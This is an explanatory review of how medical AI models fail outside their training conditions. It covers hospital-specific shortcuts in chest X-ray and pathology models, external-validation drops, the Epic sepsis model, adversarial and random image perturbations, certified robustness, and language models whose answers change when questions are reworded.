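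Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. Removing the tokens would not have been enough to hide the source, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

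For pneumonia, they trained three versions of the network and measured the AUC of each on images it had not seen:

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The version trained on both scored 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 in Indiana. The same network scored only 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai's, which suggests that the drop in Indiana was not a loss of skill.

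A rule that knows only the hospital shows where the 0.931 came from. Let it flag every Mount Sinai image and no NIH image. Of the 15,868 images with pneumonia, 14,515 are from Mount Sinai, so the rule has a true-positive rate of about 0.915. Of the 138,648 without it, 27,881 are from Mount Sinai, a false-positive rate of about 0.20. For a rule with only two possible scores, and with ties counted as half, the AUC is

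$$\frac{\text{TPR} + (1-\text{FPR})}{2} = \frac{0.915 + 0.799}{2} \approx 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues applied a rule of this kind to their test images, and it scored 0.861, higher than any of their networks scored within a single hospital.

The AUC measures how often the network ranks an ill patient above a healthy one, and in about three-quarters of these pairs in the pooled data, the two patients come from different hospitals. For the network to reach 0.931 overall with the within-hospital scores in the table, it must have ranked about 98% of these cross-hospital pairs correctly. The hospital-only rule ranks almost the same share correctly. Some of this success may be legitimate, because Mount Sinai's patients really were sicker. Even the version trained only on Mount Sinai images, which had no NIH images to compare them with, must have ranked about 89% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly.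 But a doctor at either hospital compares patients within that hospital, and the pooled score was far too high for that task.

To test whether the shortcut also harms performance, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall pneumonia prevalence was 5% in every set, and only the split between the hospitals varied. With 5% at each, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals' images and fell to 0.641 on Indiana's. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 and 0.683. A stronger shortcut thus made the network look better in testing and probably perform worse elsewhere. The drop in Indiana is uncertain because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia, so the 95% confidence intervals for its scores are wide and overlap.

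A network used within a single hospital can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, the researchers' network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images after the experiment.

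Some shortcuts exist at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network trained to find collapsed lungs may learn to find tubes instead. Zech and colleagues point out that such a model could pass external validation and still be of little use, because the patients who most need it have not yet been treated. AHRQ, a US agency for healthcare research, gives a similar example for sepsis, in which a model that associates intensive care with high risk may underestimate the danger to a patient on a general ward. Testing at another hospital would not expose either fault, though an explanation of the model's output might.

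### How large is the usual drop?

Zech and colleagues studied one disease and one type of network. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) covers 86 deep learning algorithms for radiology, of which 70 (81%) performed worse on outside data. Performance fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 algorithms (49%), and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). None of the study characteristics that Yu and colleagues examined predicted the size of the fall.

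Even if hospitals did not differ at all, about half of the algorithms would score lower on the second test by chance, so the 81% is less striking than it first appears. Chance is a less likely explanation for the falls of 0.10 or more. Suleman and colleagues found a smaller typical loss, a median AUC drop of about 0.03, in studies published from 2022 to 2025. But this is weak evidence of progress, because only six studies met their criteria and their table lists one as detecting prostate cancer on scans of the nasopharynx, which is apparently an error.

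Part of the drop may be due to chance, because a model's first test score can be unusually high. A model at the University of Chicago detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.76, but scored 0.67 on a second set of 5,893 patients from the same institution. Differences in age, sex, immunisation, severity, equipment and date did not account for the gap. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) therefore retrained the model on 200 random resamples of its original training patients. The new versions averaged 0.71 on the original test set and 0.66 on the second set, and none reached 0.76.

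The researchers conclude that the first model may have benefited from a favourable split of the data. On their averages, the gap shrinks from 0.09 to 0.05, so luck would explain a little under half of it. This may overstate the role of luck, because they sampled patients with replacement. Each new training set contained repeats and so fewer different patients, which alone could lower the scores. Still, models built in the same way from the same pool of patients ranged from 0.66 to 0.73 on one test set. A team that tries several versions and publishes the best will tend to see that version's score fall at the next test, even if nothing about the patients has changed.

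Most published models have never been tested on outside data. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) found external validation in 18.8% of 213 studies, while the average AUC of the classification studies was 0.960. In intensive care, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* (2026) counted 27 externally validated studies of sepsis among 75, only three of which had prospective evidence.

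The size of the true average drop is therefore uncertain. Reviews such as Yu and colleagues' can count only results published in journals, so publication bias could push the estimate either way. Developers whose model failed at a second hospital may leave that result out or never publish, which would make the published record too favourable. But independent researchers have more reason to write up a surprising failure of a well-known product than a routine success.

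Some models do transfer. Suleman and colleagues include a network that distinguished COVID-19 from influenza and normal CT scans with an AUC of 0.91 on internal data and 0.90 on external data, and one that classified bone tumours with an accuracy of 92.3% and 91.1% respectively. *Explainable Machine Learning Model for Predicting Persistent Sepsis-Associated Acute Kidney Injury* reports an internal AUC of 0.870 and external ones from 0.852 to 0.983, with several above the internal score. The model was the same on every dataset, so the higher scores probably mean that the outside patients were easier to tell apart. Similarly, a lower score elsewhere may mean that the patients were harder to tell apart, not that the model has a defect.

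The two single-hospital networks in Zech and colleagues' table did not score significantly lower in Indiana than at home, so they are often counted as successes too. But the Indiana data included 39 cases of pneumonia, and the interval for the NIH-trained network ran from 0.644 to 0.807, which is compatible with either no loss or a loss of 0.10.

### Hospital signatures in pathology foundation models

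Developers of foundation models hoped that training on much larger and more varied collections would reduce this dependence on the source. Pathology is a good test because laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently. A pathology foundation model learns from huge numbers of unlabelled tissue images. It turns each small patch of a slide into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the patch, and a hospital can then train a simple classifier on the embeddings for its own task. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) explain in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that this kind of training rewards a model for capturing any structure that recurs in the images. Such structures include a laboratory's stain as well as tumours.

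de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten such models in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. They took 2,000 patches covering five cancer types from five centres. Using the embeddings of a model named Phikon-v2, a simple classifier identified the cancer type correctly 83% of the time and the centre 99.3% of the time. For each patch, the team also found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings and calculated a robustness index:

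$$R = \frac{\text{number of neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{number of neighbours from the same centre}}$$

Only Virchow2 scored above 1 (1.2), so its embeddings grouped patches more by cancer than by centre. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. When a classifier based on Phikon-v2's embeddings confused two cancer types, the nearest misleading neighbours came from the patch's own centre more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

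*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, confirmed the pattern, finding robustness deficits in all 20 models it examined on tissue from 34 centres. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, reports that the hospital of origin could be predicted from the embeddings with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the training data had associated its hospital with healthy tissue. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust; *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer, cites a correlation of 0.69 from the study.

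These models may still be useful at other hospitals, because an embedding can contain information that identifies the hospital without a classifier relying on it. Grisi and colleagues make this distinction with 20 models and 20,400 patches of lymph node. The hospital could be identified from every model's embeddings, with accuracies between 0.91 and 1.00, but so could the presence of a tumour. The differences between hospitals are easy to detect, since even a network trained only on ordinary photographs identified the hospital with an accuracy of 0.91.

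The researchers then tested whether each patch was closer to patches with the same diagnosis from other centres or to patches with a different diagnosis from the same centre. For 13 of the 20 models, the typical patch was closer to those with the same diagnosis. But every model placed some patches closer to those from the same centre, from 9% of patches in the best model to 99% in the worst.

Whether the signature leads to errors also depends on the task. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* (2026) found that ten models still performed well on new centres and scanners when they only had to detect whether a slide contained a tumour, but performance fell clearly on the harder task of sorting patches into several tissue types. This drop did not appear in tests that mixed patches from all sources in training and testing. Some apparently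 external tests may also overstate performance because, as *Foundation Models in Cancer Pathology* (2026) points out, developers often pretrain these models on the public collections that researchers later use to test them.

Additional training can remove much of the signature. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, gave ten models such training and measured the effect with a later version of the robustness index. This version counts only the neighbours that match a patch in either diagnosis or centre, but not both, and the score is the share of these that match in diagnosis, from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and overall performance on other tasks also improved. The researchers work for a company, Waiv, and their paper does not disclose the training method.

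*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a reproducible method that uses a public set of tissue samples, prepared with 13 staining protocols and imaged on seven scanners, giving 91 versions of each spot. Training moves the embeddings of the same spot under two conditions closer together and those of different spots further apart. Across seven models, the index rose to between 0.84 and 0.91. These figures are somewhat inflated because the team also used the index to choose which version of each model to keep. Better evidence is that average scores for predicting gene activity and classifying tumours also improved for every model, although the probabilities became less accurate for several models. The method addresses differences in stains and scanners, but not in patients, prevalence or labels.

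### Is the problem peculiar to deep learning?

The most widely discussed failure of this kind in American hospitals involved a model sold by Epic, a supplier of electronic health records. The model, which is not a deep network, warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When Wong and colleagues at Michigan Medicine tested it on their own patients in 2021, they found an AUC of 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of this first version, so in at least one test it did worse than random guessing, which scores 0.5.

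*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes the first version of Epic's sepsis model as a penalised regression with fixed coefficients. It multiplied each input by a weight and added up the results. A penalty kept the weights small, and every user had the same ones. The way sepsis was labelled explains part of the gap at Michigan. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

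Epic released a second version in November 2022. It combines many decision trees, so it isn't deep learning either, and it trains on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Performance still varied widely between institutions, and staff received many alerts, most of them false. The AUCs are much higher than Michigan's, but local training can't explain all of the improvement, because Epic changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis at the same time.

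*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) found a similar pattern in other Epic tools, whose scores were lower and more variable in outside tests than Epic had reported. Epic told the health-technology journalist Vaidya that most of those studies had examined its first-generation models and that it already advises customers to validate and customise locally. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* lists a non-Epic example, another tree-based sepsis model whose AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75 at a new site.

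Distribution shift is a problem for any model that learns from past cases, and it is unfair to cite it as a reason to prefer an older statistical model without testing both. Deep learning differs in that it can use raw images. A regression model can use only the inputs people select for it, and a reviewer can question each one. CheXNet was not given the hospital as an input, but Zech and colleagues' network could identify the hospital from most regions of the image.

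### What can developers and hospitals do?

Training on data from many hospitals is the most obvious remedy, and some evidence supports it. In Indiana, Zech and colleagues' network did best when it had been trained on data from both other sources. Suleman and colleagues cite a study of 610,000 chest X-rays from five institutions in which models trained jointly did better than those trained at one site when tested elsewhere. But pooling hospitals with different rates of disease also creates a shortcut, because a model can predict disease partly by recognising the hospital. Developers can reduce that risk by balancing prevalence across sites, though this means discarding data, and by keeping whole hospitals out of training for use in the final test. If images from every hospital appear in both the training and test sets, using the shortcut raises the model's test score.

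Local validation measures how well a model works on a hospital's own patients. It also lets the hospital choose its own cut-off. When Zech and colleagues set the cut-off to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, specificity was 71% on the pooled images but 23% in Indiana, where the network would have flagged about three-quarters of the patients without pneumonia.

Testing a model precisely takes many cases. Indiana's 39 pneumonia cases gave a margin of error of about ±0.07. Because the margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, reducing it to ±0.02 would take about 480 cases, or about 47,000 X-rays at Indiana's rate. A small clinic cannot collect that many in a reasonable time. It could test a sample with extra positive cases, but such samples are prone to selection bias. Suleman and colleagues judged the neck-fracture study to be at high risk of this bias because half of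 its 100 test patients had fractures.

Retraining on local data needs even more cases. At the University of Chicago, a model whose last stage was retrained from scratch on part of the second patient set scored 0.61, below the existing model's 0.67, perhaps because it had fewer patients to learn from. Adjusting the existing model instead gave 0.70, which was not a significant improvement.

A successful local test also goes out of date, so hospitals need to monitor a model after they install it. If its sensitivity fell from 80% to 70%, a hospital would need about 110 confirmed cases of pneumonia to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of detecting one that hadn't happened. At a prevalence of 5%, that means roughly 2,200 X-rays, each with a reliable diagnosis. For sepsis, the diagnosis becomes harder to interpret once the model is in use. If a warning leads to early antibiotics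 that prevent sepsis, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

Monitoring the inputs is quicker because it doesn't require diagnoses. Software can compare this week's images, or the model's scores for them, with last year's, and detect the change caused by a new scanner within days. This comparison doesn't show whether the change affects accuracy, and it will miss a change in how doctors define the disease, because the images stay the same.

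The same comparison also works for individual patients. An unfamiliar-input detector scores how much each image differs from the training data, for example by measuring the distance between its embedding and those of the training images. Another method trains a second network to compress and rebuild images like those in the training set, and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system abstains and passes the case to a person.

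Abstention is useful only if the network abstains more often on the cases it would get wrong. In the first section's example, the network was wrong about 105 of 1,000 patients, an error rate of 10.5%. If it abstained on 200 patients who included 60 of those errors, it would be wrong about 45 of the other 800, or 5.6%. If it chose the 200 at random, the rate would stay at about 10.5%, and the radiologists would still have 200 more images to read.

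Detectors are most reliable at catching obvious mistakes, such as a wrist X-ray sent to a chest model or a badly blurred image. Networks can recognise a hospital from almost any part of an image, so a sensitive detector might reject everything from a new hospital, including the many images the model would have classified correctly. A less sensitive detector would let through the unfamiliar cases it was installed to catch. Neither would prevent an error caused by a shortcut in an ordinary-looking image, such as when a model that relies on chest tubes to identify collapsed lungs misses one in a patient without a tube.

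## How small a change to the input can make a network wrong?

A network can also fail on patients from the hospital that supplied its training data if something disturbs the image. The patient may breathe during the scan, the lens may be out of focus, or software may compress the file too much. How much disturbance a network tolerates depends heavily on whether the disturbance is random or is the most damaging change of that size. A network may withstand random noise that anyone can see but fail after a damaging change too faint to notice.

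### Average and worst-case robustness

Let *x* be an image with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), *y* its correct label, and δ a list of changes, one per pixel. A radius ε limits the size of δ. The worst-case loss is the highest loss that any permitted change can cause:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) calls a change that solves this problem an adversarial perturbation. A network's worst-case error at ε is the share of test images for which at least one permitted change δ, however unusual, gives a wrong answer.

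Probabilistic robustness is the share of permitted changes that leave the answer correct. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, define it for one image as

$$\mathrm{PR}(x,\varepsilon)=\Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]$$

where δ comes at random from a stated distribution within the radius. Testers can estimate it by sampling, and if no error occurs, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound on the error rate. This is much cheaper than testing on new patients, because the original diagnosis still applies to every disturbed copy.

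Both measures depend on how we define the size of a change. One common choice, the maximum norm, is the largest change to any single pixel. Another, the Euclidean norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Neither norm measures medical importance. Erasing a 4 by 4 pixel spot that is 0.1 brighter than its surroundings has a Euclidean norm of 0.4 but might remove the only sign of a tumour. Brightening a whole 224 by 224 image by 0.05 has a Euclidean norm of 11.2 but does not change the diagnosis.

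### Why many faint changes add up

The simplest possible classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results and flags the image if the score is above a cut-off. Suppose that it takes 50,176 pixels (224 by 224) and that every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. Now change each pixel by 0.01 up or down, about two and a half of the 255 steps between black and white. The score changes by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{50{,}176} w_i\,\delta_i$$

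in which every term is +0.00001 or −0.00001.

If the signs of the changes are random, most of the terms cancel, and the typical total is 0.00001 × √50,176, or about 0.002. If each sign is chosen to match its weight's, nothing cancels and the total is 0.00001 × 50,176, or about 0.5. The chosen change has 224 times the effect of the random one, although both alter every pixel by the same amount.

If an image scores 0.3 above the cut-off, the chosen change is more than enough to flip the answer. A change with random signs has less than a one in 10³⁸⁰⁰ chance of flipping it, by a standard bound on sums of independent terms. At this radius, the image therefore fails the worst-case test, although its probabilistic robustness against random signs is practically 1.

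For *n* pixels with weights of equal size, the ratio between the two effects is √*n*. For a mammogram of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the ratio would be 1,024. High-dimensional inputs are fragile because invisible changes to a great many pixels, each with almost no effect alone, can all push the output in the same direction. Unequal weights lower the ratio, but it stays large if many pixels have some influence.

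A deep network's output is nearly linear over a small enough region of inputs, though not overall. The gradient calculation that shows how the loss responds to each weight during training can also show whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the loss. An attack called projected gradient descent takes a small step in the most damaging direction, recalculates, and repeats, pulling the image back whenever it leaves the permitted radius. Depth can make a network more vulnerable, because each layer may enlarge the change it receives. If each layer enlarges it by a factor of 1.5, the change is about 3,300 times larger after 20 layers.

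Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe the same contrast geometrically. In most random directions, an image is far from the boundary where the network's answer changes, so it usually takes a lot of random noise to cause an error. But for virtually any image, the boundary is very close in some direction. Researchers disagree about why training leaves such directions. One explanation is that networks rely on faint patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see.

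### Blur, noise and bad exposure

Most disturbances in a hospital occur without an adversary. To test their effects, researchers add known faults to images and measure performance again. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C, a widely copied benchmark that does this for ordinary photographs. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) notes that medical imaging has been slower to adopt the method. One medical version, MediMeta-C, applies seven faults, such as motion blur and poor contrast, at five strengths. It includes chest X-rays, mammograms, retinal images and blood cells, according to *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026). *RobustMedSAM* (2026) matches some of the faults to the imaging equipment, with speckle for ultrasound and movement artefacts for CT and MRI.

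Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao tested two standard networks on PathMNIST, a set of 107,180 images of bowel tissue in nine classes. The smaller network, ResNet-18, classified 90.7% of clean test images correctly. Under random motion blur its probabilistic robustness was 40.2%, meaning it classified fewer than half of the blurred versions correctly. Its robustness was 66.0% with the image out of focus, 77.0% with altered colour saturation, and 62.8% or 76.8% depending on the direction of a brightness change. The larger ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images but hardly better under motion blur, at 40.7%.

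These familiar faults cause large losses, but the losses don't translate directly into errors in a laboratory. The standard PathMNIST images are only 28 pixels wide, so a blur of a few pixels destroys detail that a full-size slide would keep. The researchers also simulated the faults and did not measure how often real scanners produce them at that strength.

It also matters whether a test measures accuracy or only consistency. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026) compares the tumour outline that a program draws on a clean scan with the one it draws on a damaged copy, and uses the overlap only to measure stability. A program that drew the same incomplete outline on both scans would get a perfect score.

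### Invented detail in reconstructed scans

CT and MRI scanners record measurements from which software calculates an image. Patients benefit from faster scans and lower doses of radiation, but both leave the software with less information, so many images may fit the measurements equally well. A reconstruction network selects one based on what was typical of its training images.

In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI* (2020), Antun, Renna and colleagues found that almost undetectable changes to the image or the measurements could cause severe artefacts. Small structures such as a tumour could disappear from the reconstructed image, and some networks produced worse images when given more measurements.

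Some of this sensitivity is hard to avoid. Suppose two patients are identical except that one has a small lesion. Their true images differ by 1 unit, but the scanner barely registers the lesion, so their measurements differ by only 0.01. Software that shows the lesion in one patient and not in the other has to magnify that difference a hundredfold. Noise of the same size and pattern would then put a lesion into the healthy patient's image. Software that magnifies less would be more stable but would miss the real lesion.

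Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucinations in medical devices* that no later processing can restore diagnostic detail that a scanner failed to record. The researchers, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration, also report that adding noise to the training data makes reconstruction more stable but somewhat reduces performance. They define a hallucination as an error that is plausible to the person or program using the output. In one of their examples, a network sharpened a quarter-resolution CT image and added two loops of bowel and some plaque-like features that aren't in the patient. A reader would need the full scan to discover this, whereas the streaks that a conventional method produces from incomplete data are obvious.

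Granstedt and colleagues conclude that a device that makes fewer serious errors than an older one could still harm more patients, because clinicians would catch fewer of its errors. Their bowel example shows that such errors can happen without an attacker, but it is a single image, so it doesn't show how often they happen.

### Rewording a question

For a language model, a disturbance might be a typing error or a different way of asking the same thing. There is no obvious equivalent of ε, because a tiny edit can reverse the meaning, as when "patient has chest pain" becomes "patient denies chest pain". Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, therefore screened their rewordings for changes in meaning. They generated 2,000 from 200 medical questions, filtered them with software and had a clinician review the remainder, which left 1,761.

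They tested 16 fairly small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights each, and used two measures that resemble the two kinds of robustness for images. The first is the share of rewordings that change a model's answer. The second is the share of questions for which at least one rewording turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. The second can be much higher than the first. For example, if each of nine rewordings had an independent 5% chance of changing whether the answer was right, at least one would do so for about 37% of questions. Additional medical training did not consistently make the models more stable. Changes in a model's confidence were only weakly related to changes in its answers, so a drop in confidence would be an unreliable warning.

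Patients' messages are less tidy than exam questions. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered cancer patients' questions and health posts from Reddit, then compared the advice of four models, including GPT-4. Advice on whether to manage the problem at home changed about 7 percentage points more often with typing errors than in the unaltered baseline, about 6 points more often with extra spaces, and about 13 points more often with a more colourful, dramatic style. Simple rules inserted the typing errors and spaces, so those changes could not add medical content, but the style result is harder to interpret because a language model rewrote the messages and made them longer.

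Other results are more reassuring. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested three models with typing errors, missing words and words that sound alike. Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 combinations of model, task and type of error. It fell by more than half in 15 combinations, 12 of which involved judging the emotion in tweets. In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026), rewording a question changed a system's accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.3 points, but typing errors in a clinical term lowered it by 5.9 points.

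A small change to a prompt can change many of a model's answers while barely affecting its overall accuracy. In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) added a sentence expressing urgency and anxiety to 949 diagnostic questions. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell only from 59.9% to 58.7%, but 13.6% of its answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. These figures imply that about 7.4% got worse and 6.2% got better, which nearly cancels out in the average but not for an individual patient. Some of the changes were probably due to chance, since the researchers ran the model with a setting that makes its answers vary from one run to the next.

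Rewording a question can also improve a model's answer in some ways and worsen it in others. Li and colleagues took 2,697 real questions from patients and had a model rewrite them in neutral clinical language. Given the rewritten questions, several newer models produced shorter lists of possible diagnoses, with a larger share of plausible ones, but left out more of the likely and dangerous conditions. A hospital that rewrote every question this way would get more uniform input but might miss more emergencies.

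### Changing the answer options

Another test keeps the medical problem in a multiple-choice question the same but changes the options. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" in 68 questions. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 80.9% to 42.6%. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models match patterns instead of reasoning. But the altered questions may just be harder, because a model can no longer recognise the right answer and has to reject every wrong one. Testing doctors on both versions would have helped to separate the two explanations.

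Shuffling the options is a fairer test of robustness, and strong models can do well on it. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, used 175 questions that clinicians judged unanswerable without the accompanying image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the options in their original order and 70.9% after shuffling. Without the image, it still scored 37.7%, well above the 20% expected from guessing, and shuffling reduced this to 32.0%. The order of the options therefore mattered most when the model had little other information.

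A model could give stable answers by ignoring the image altogether, so Gu and colleagues' other test, of whether answers change when they should, is also useful. For 40 questions, they replaced the image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83.3% to 51.7%, though they acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

Newer models differ widely in how often small changes to the input alter their answers. Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, asked four models to distinguish two types of brain tumour on MRI scans from 90 patients. When the researchers swapped the order in which the instructions named the two tumours, GPT-5.4 changed its answer for 5.6% of patients on contrast-enhanced scans, while MedGemma, which has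 extra medical training, changed its answer for 59.1%. Reversing the order of the image slices changed the answer for 5.6% of patients with GPT-5.4 and 23.9% with MedGemma. The task is difficult (GPT-5.4 was right 72.2% of the time), so many patients were probably close to the boundary between the two answers. That doesn't excuse the answers the models gave after the researchers removed every slice that showed the tumour. In the worst combination of model and scan type, the model still named a tumour type for 76.1% of patients, although it could have answered "unsure".

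### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training tries to remove the weakness by exposing a network to attacks as it learns. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, while adversarial training minimises the average worst-case loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights. For each batch of images, the computer searches for the most damaging changes within ε, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) used seven search steps per batch, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation.

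The method teaches the network to resist changes of the kind and size used in training, but does not guarantee resistance. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found that it did not reduce accuracy on clean chest X-rays but did on clean lung ultrasound images. On mammograms, it improved accuracy under attack by five percentage points or less at most attack strengths. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that high-resolution images are harder to attack, which is the opposite of what the linear example suggests.

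Adversarially trained networks were also still sensitive to a shift in contrast. This is less surprising given that the training covers small changes in every direction, while a shift in contrast is a large change in one direction. Combining adversarial training with altered copies of the images produced networks that handled both kinds of disturbance fairly well, but again lost some accuracy on clean ultrasound images.

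Progress on standard benchmarks has been slow. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value. Without attacks, the best networks classify nearly all of these photographs correctly. The researchers estimated that even people would level off near 90% on the attacked pictures, because some changes alter what the picture shows. The same problem arises in medicine if ε, the largest change allowed, is big enough to erase a small tumour, because training then teaches the network to give the same answer with and without the tumour.

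### Proving that no small change can matter

A certified bound is a proof of a network's local robustness around one image. For the linear classifier, the weights have a combined size of 50.176, so a change of ε per pixel moves the score by at most 50.176 × ε. An image that scores 0.3 above the cut-off therefore keeps its classification under any change smaller than 0.3 / 50.176, or about 0.006, per pixel.

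Software can track the range of possible values through each layer of a deep network, but the ranges soon become too wide. For example, if a value lies between 0 and 1, subtracting it from itself always gives 0, but a program that tracks only the range will calculate that the result could be anywhere from −1 to 1. Such overestimates accumulate over many layers, so the software may fail to certify an image that is safe.

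Randomised smoothing avoids this by changing the classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer has probability *p* (above one half), no change with a Euclidean size below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is 0.58. In practice *p* is itself an estimate from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee comes with a small, stated chance of being wrong.

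In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified that their smoothed classifier would stay correct on 49% of ImageNet test pictures under any change within a radius of 0.5. The classifier was right on 67% of unaltered pictures, compared with about 76% for a standard network of the same type. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised the certified share to 71% by using a second network to remove the smoothing noise before classification.

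A radius of 0.5 is small. An ImageNet picture contains 150,528 colour values, and a change of that size spread evenly over them would shift each by about a third of one brightness step. Brightening a 224 by 224 X-ray by 0.05 changes it by more than 20 times what the guarantee allows. This kind of certificate also doesn't cover the changes to an image that occur when a patient moves.

### Do worst cases matter if nobody is attacking?

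The worst disturbance almost never arises by chance, so a hospital could reasonably doubt that it matters. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao argue for probabilistic robustness on these grounds, and Li and colleagues make a similar case for studying how people ordinarily phrase their questions. The doubt is justified for faint pixel noise. In the linear example, the harmful pattern would never arise by accident, however many patients were scanned, and a low score under attack is poor evidence of how the network will perform on the next thousand scans. That score becomes relevant if somebody wants the network to fail and can alter its input.

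The objection doesn't apply to the results that involved no search for the worst case. Motion blur, typing errors and reversed image slices all caused errors or changed answers, and the invented bowel loops came from a low-resolution scan. The artefacts that Antun and colleagues produced with specially constructed changes matter much less in a hospital without attackers, but their finding that small structures can disappear is still a concern there.

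Probabilistic robustness also has a limitation, because it depends on the assumed distribution of disturbances. If 1% of a laboratory's images had motion blur like that in the PathMNIST test, ResNet-18's overall accuracy would fall only from 90.7% to 90.2%. If the blur were scattered at random, each patient would face a slightly higher risk of misclassification. But if it all came from one faulty scanner, every patient whose tissue went through that scanner would have only a 40% chance of a correct classification until somebody noticed the fault.

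## Who could attack a medical AI system, and what has been shown?

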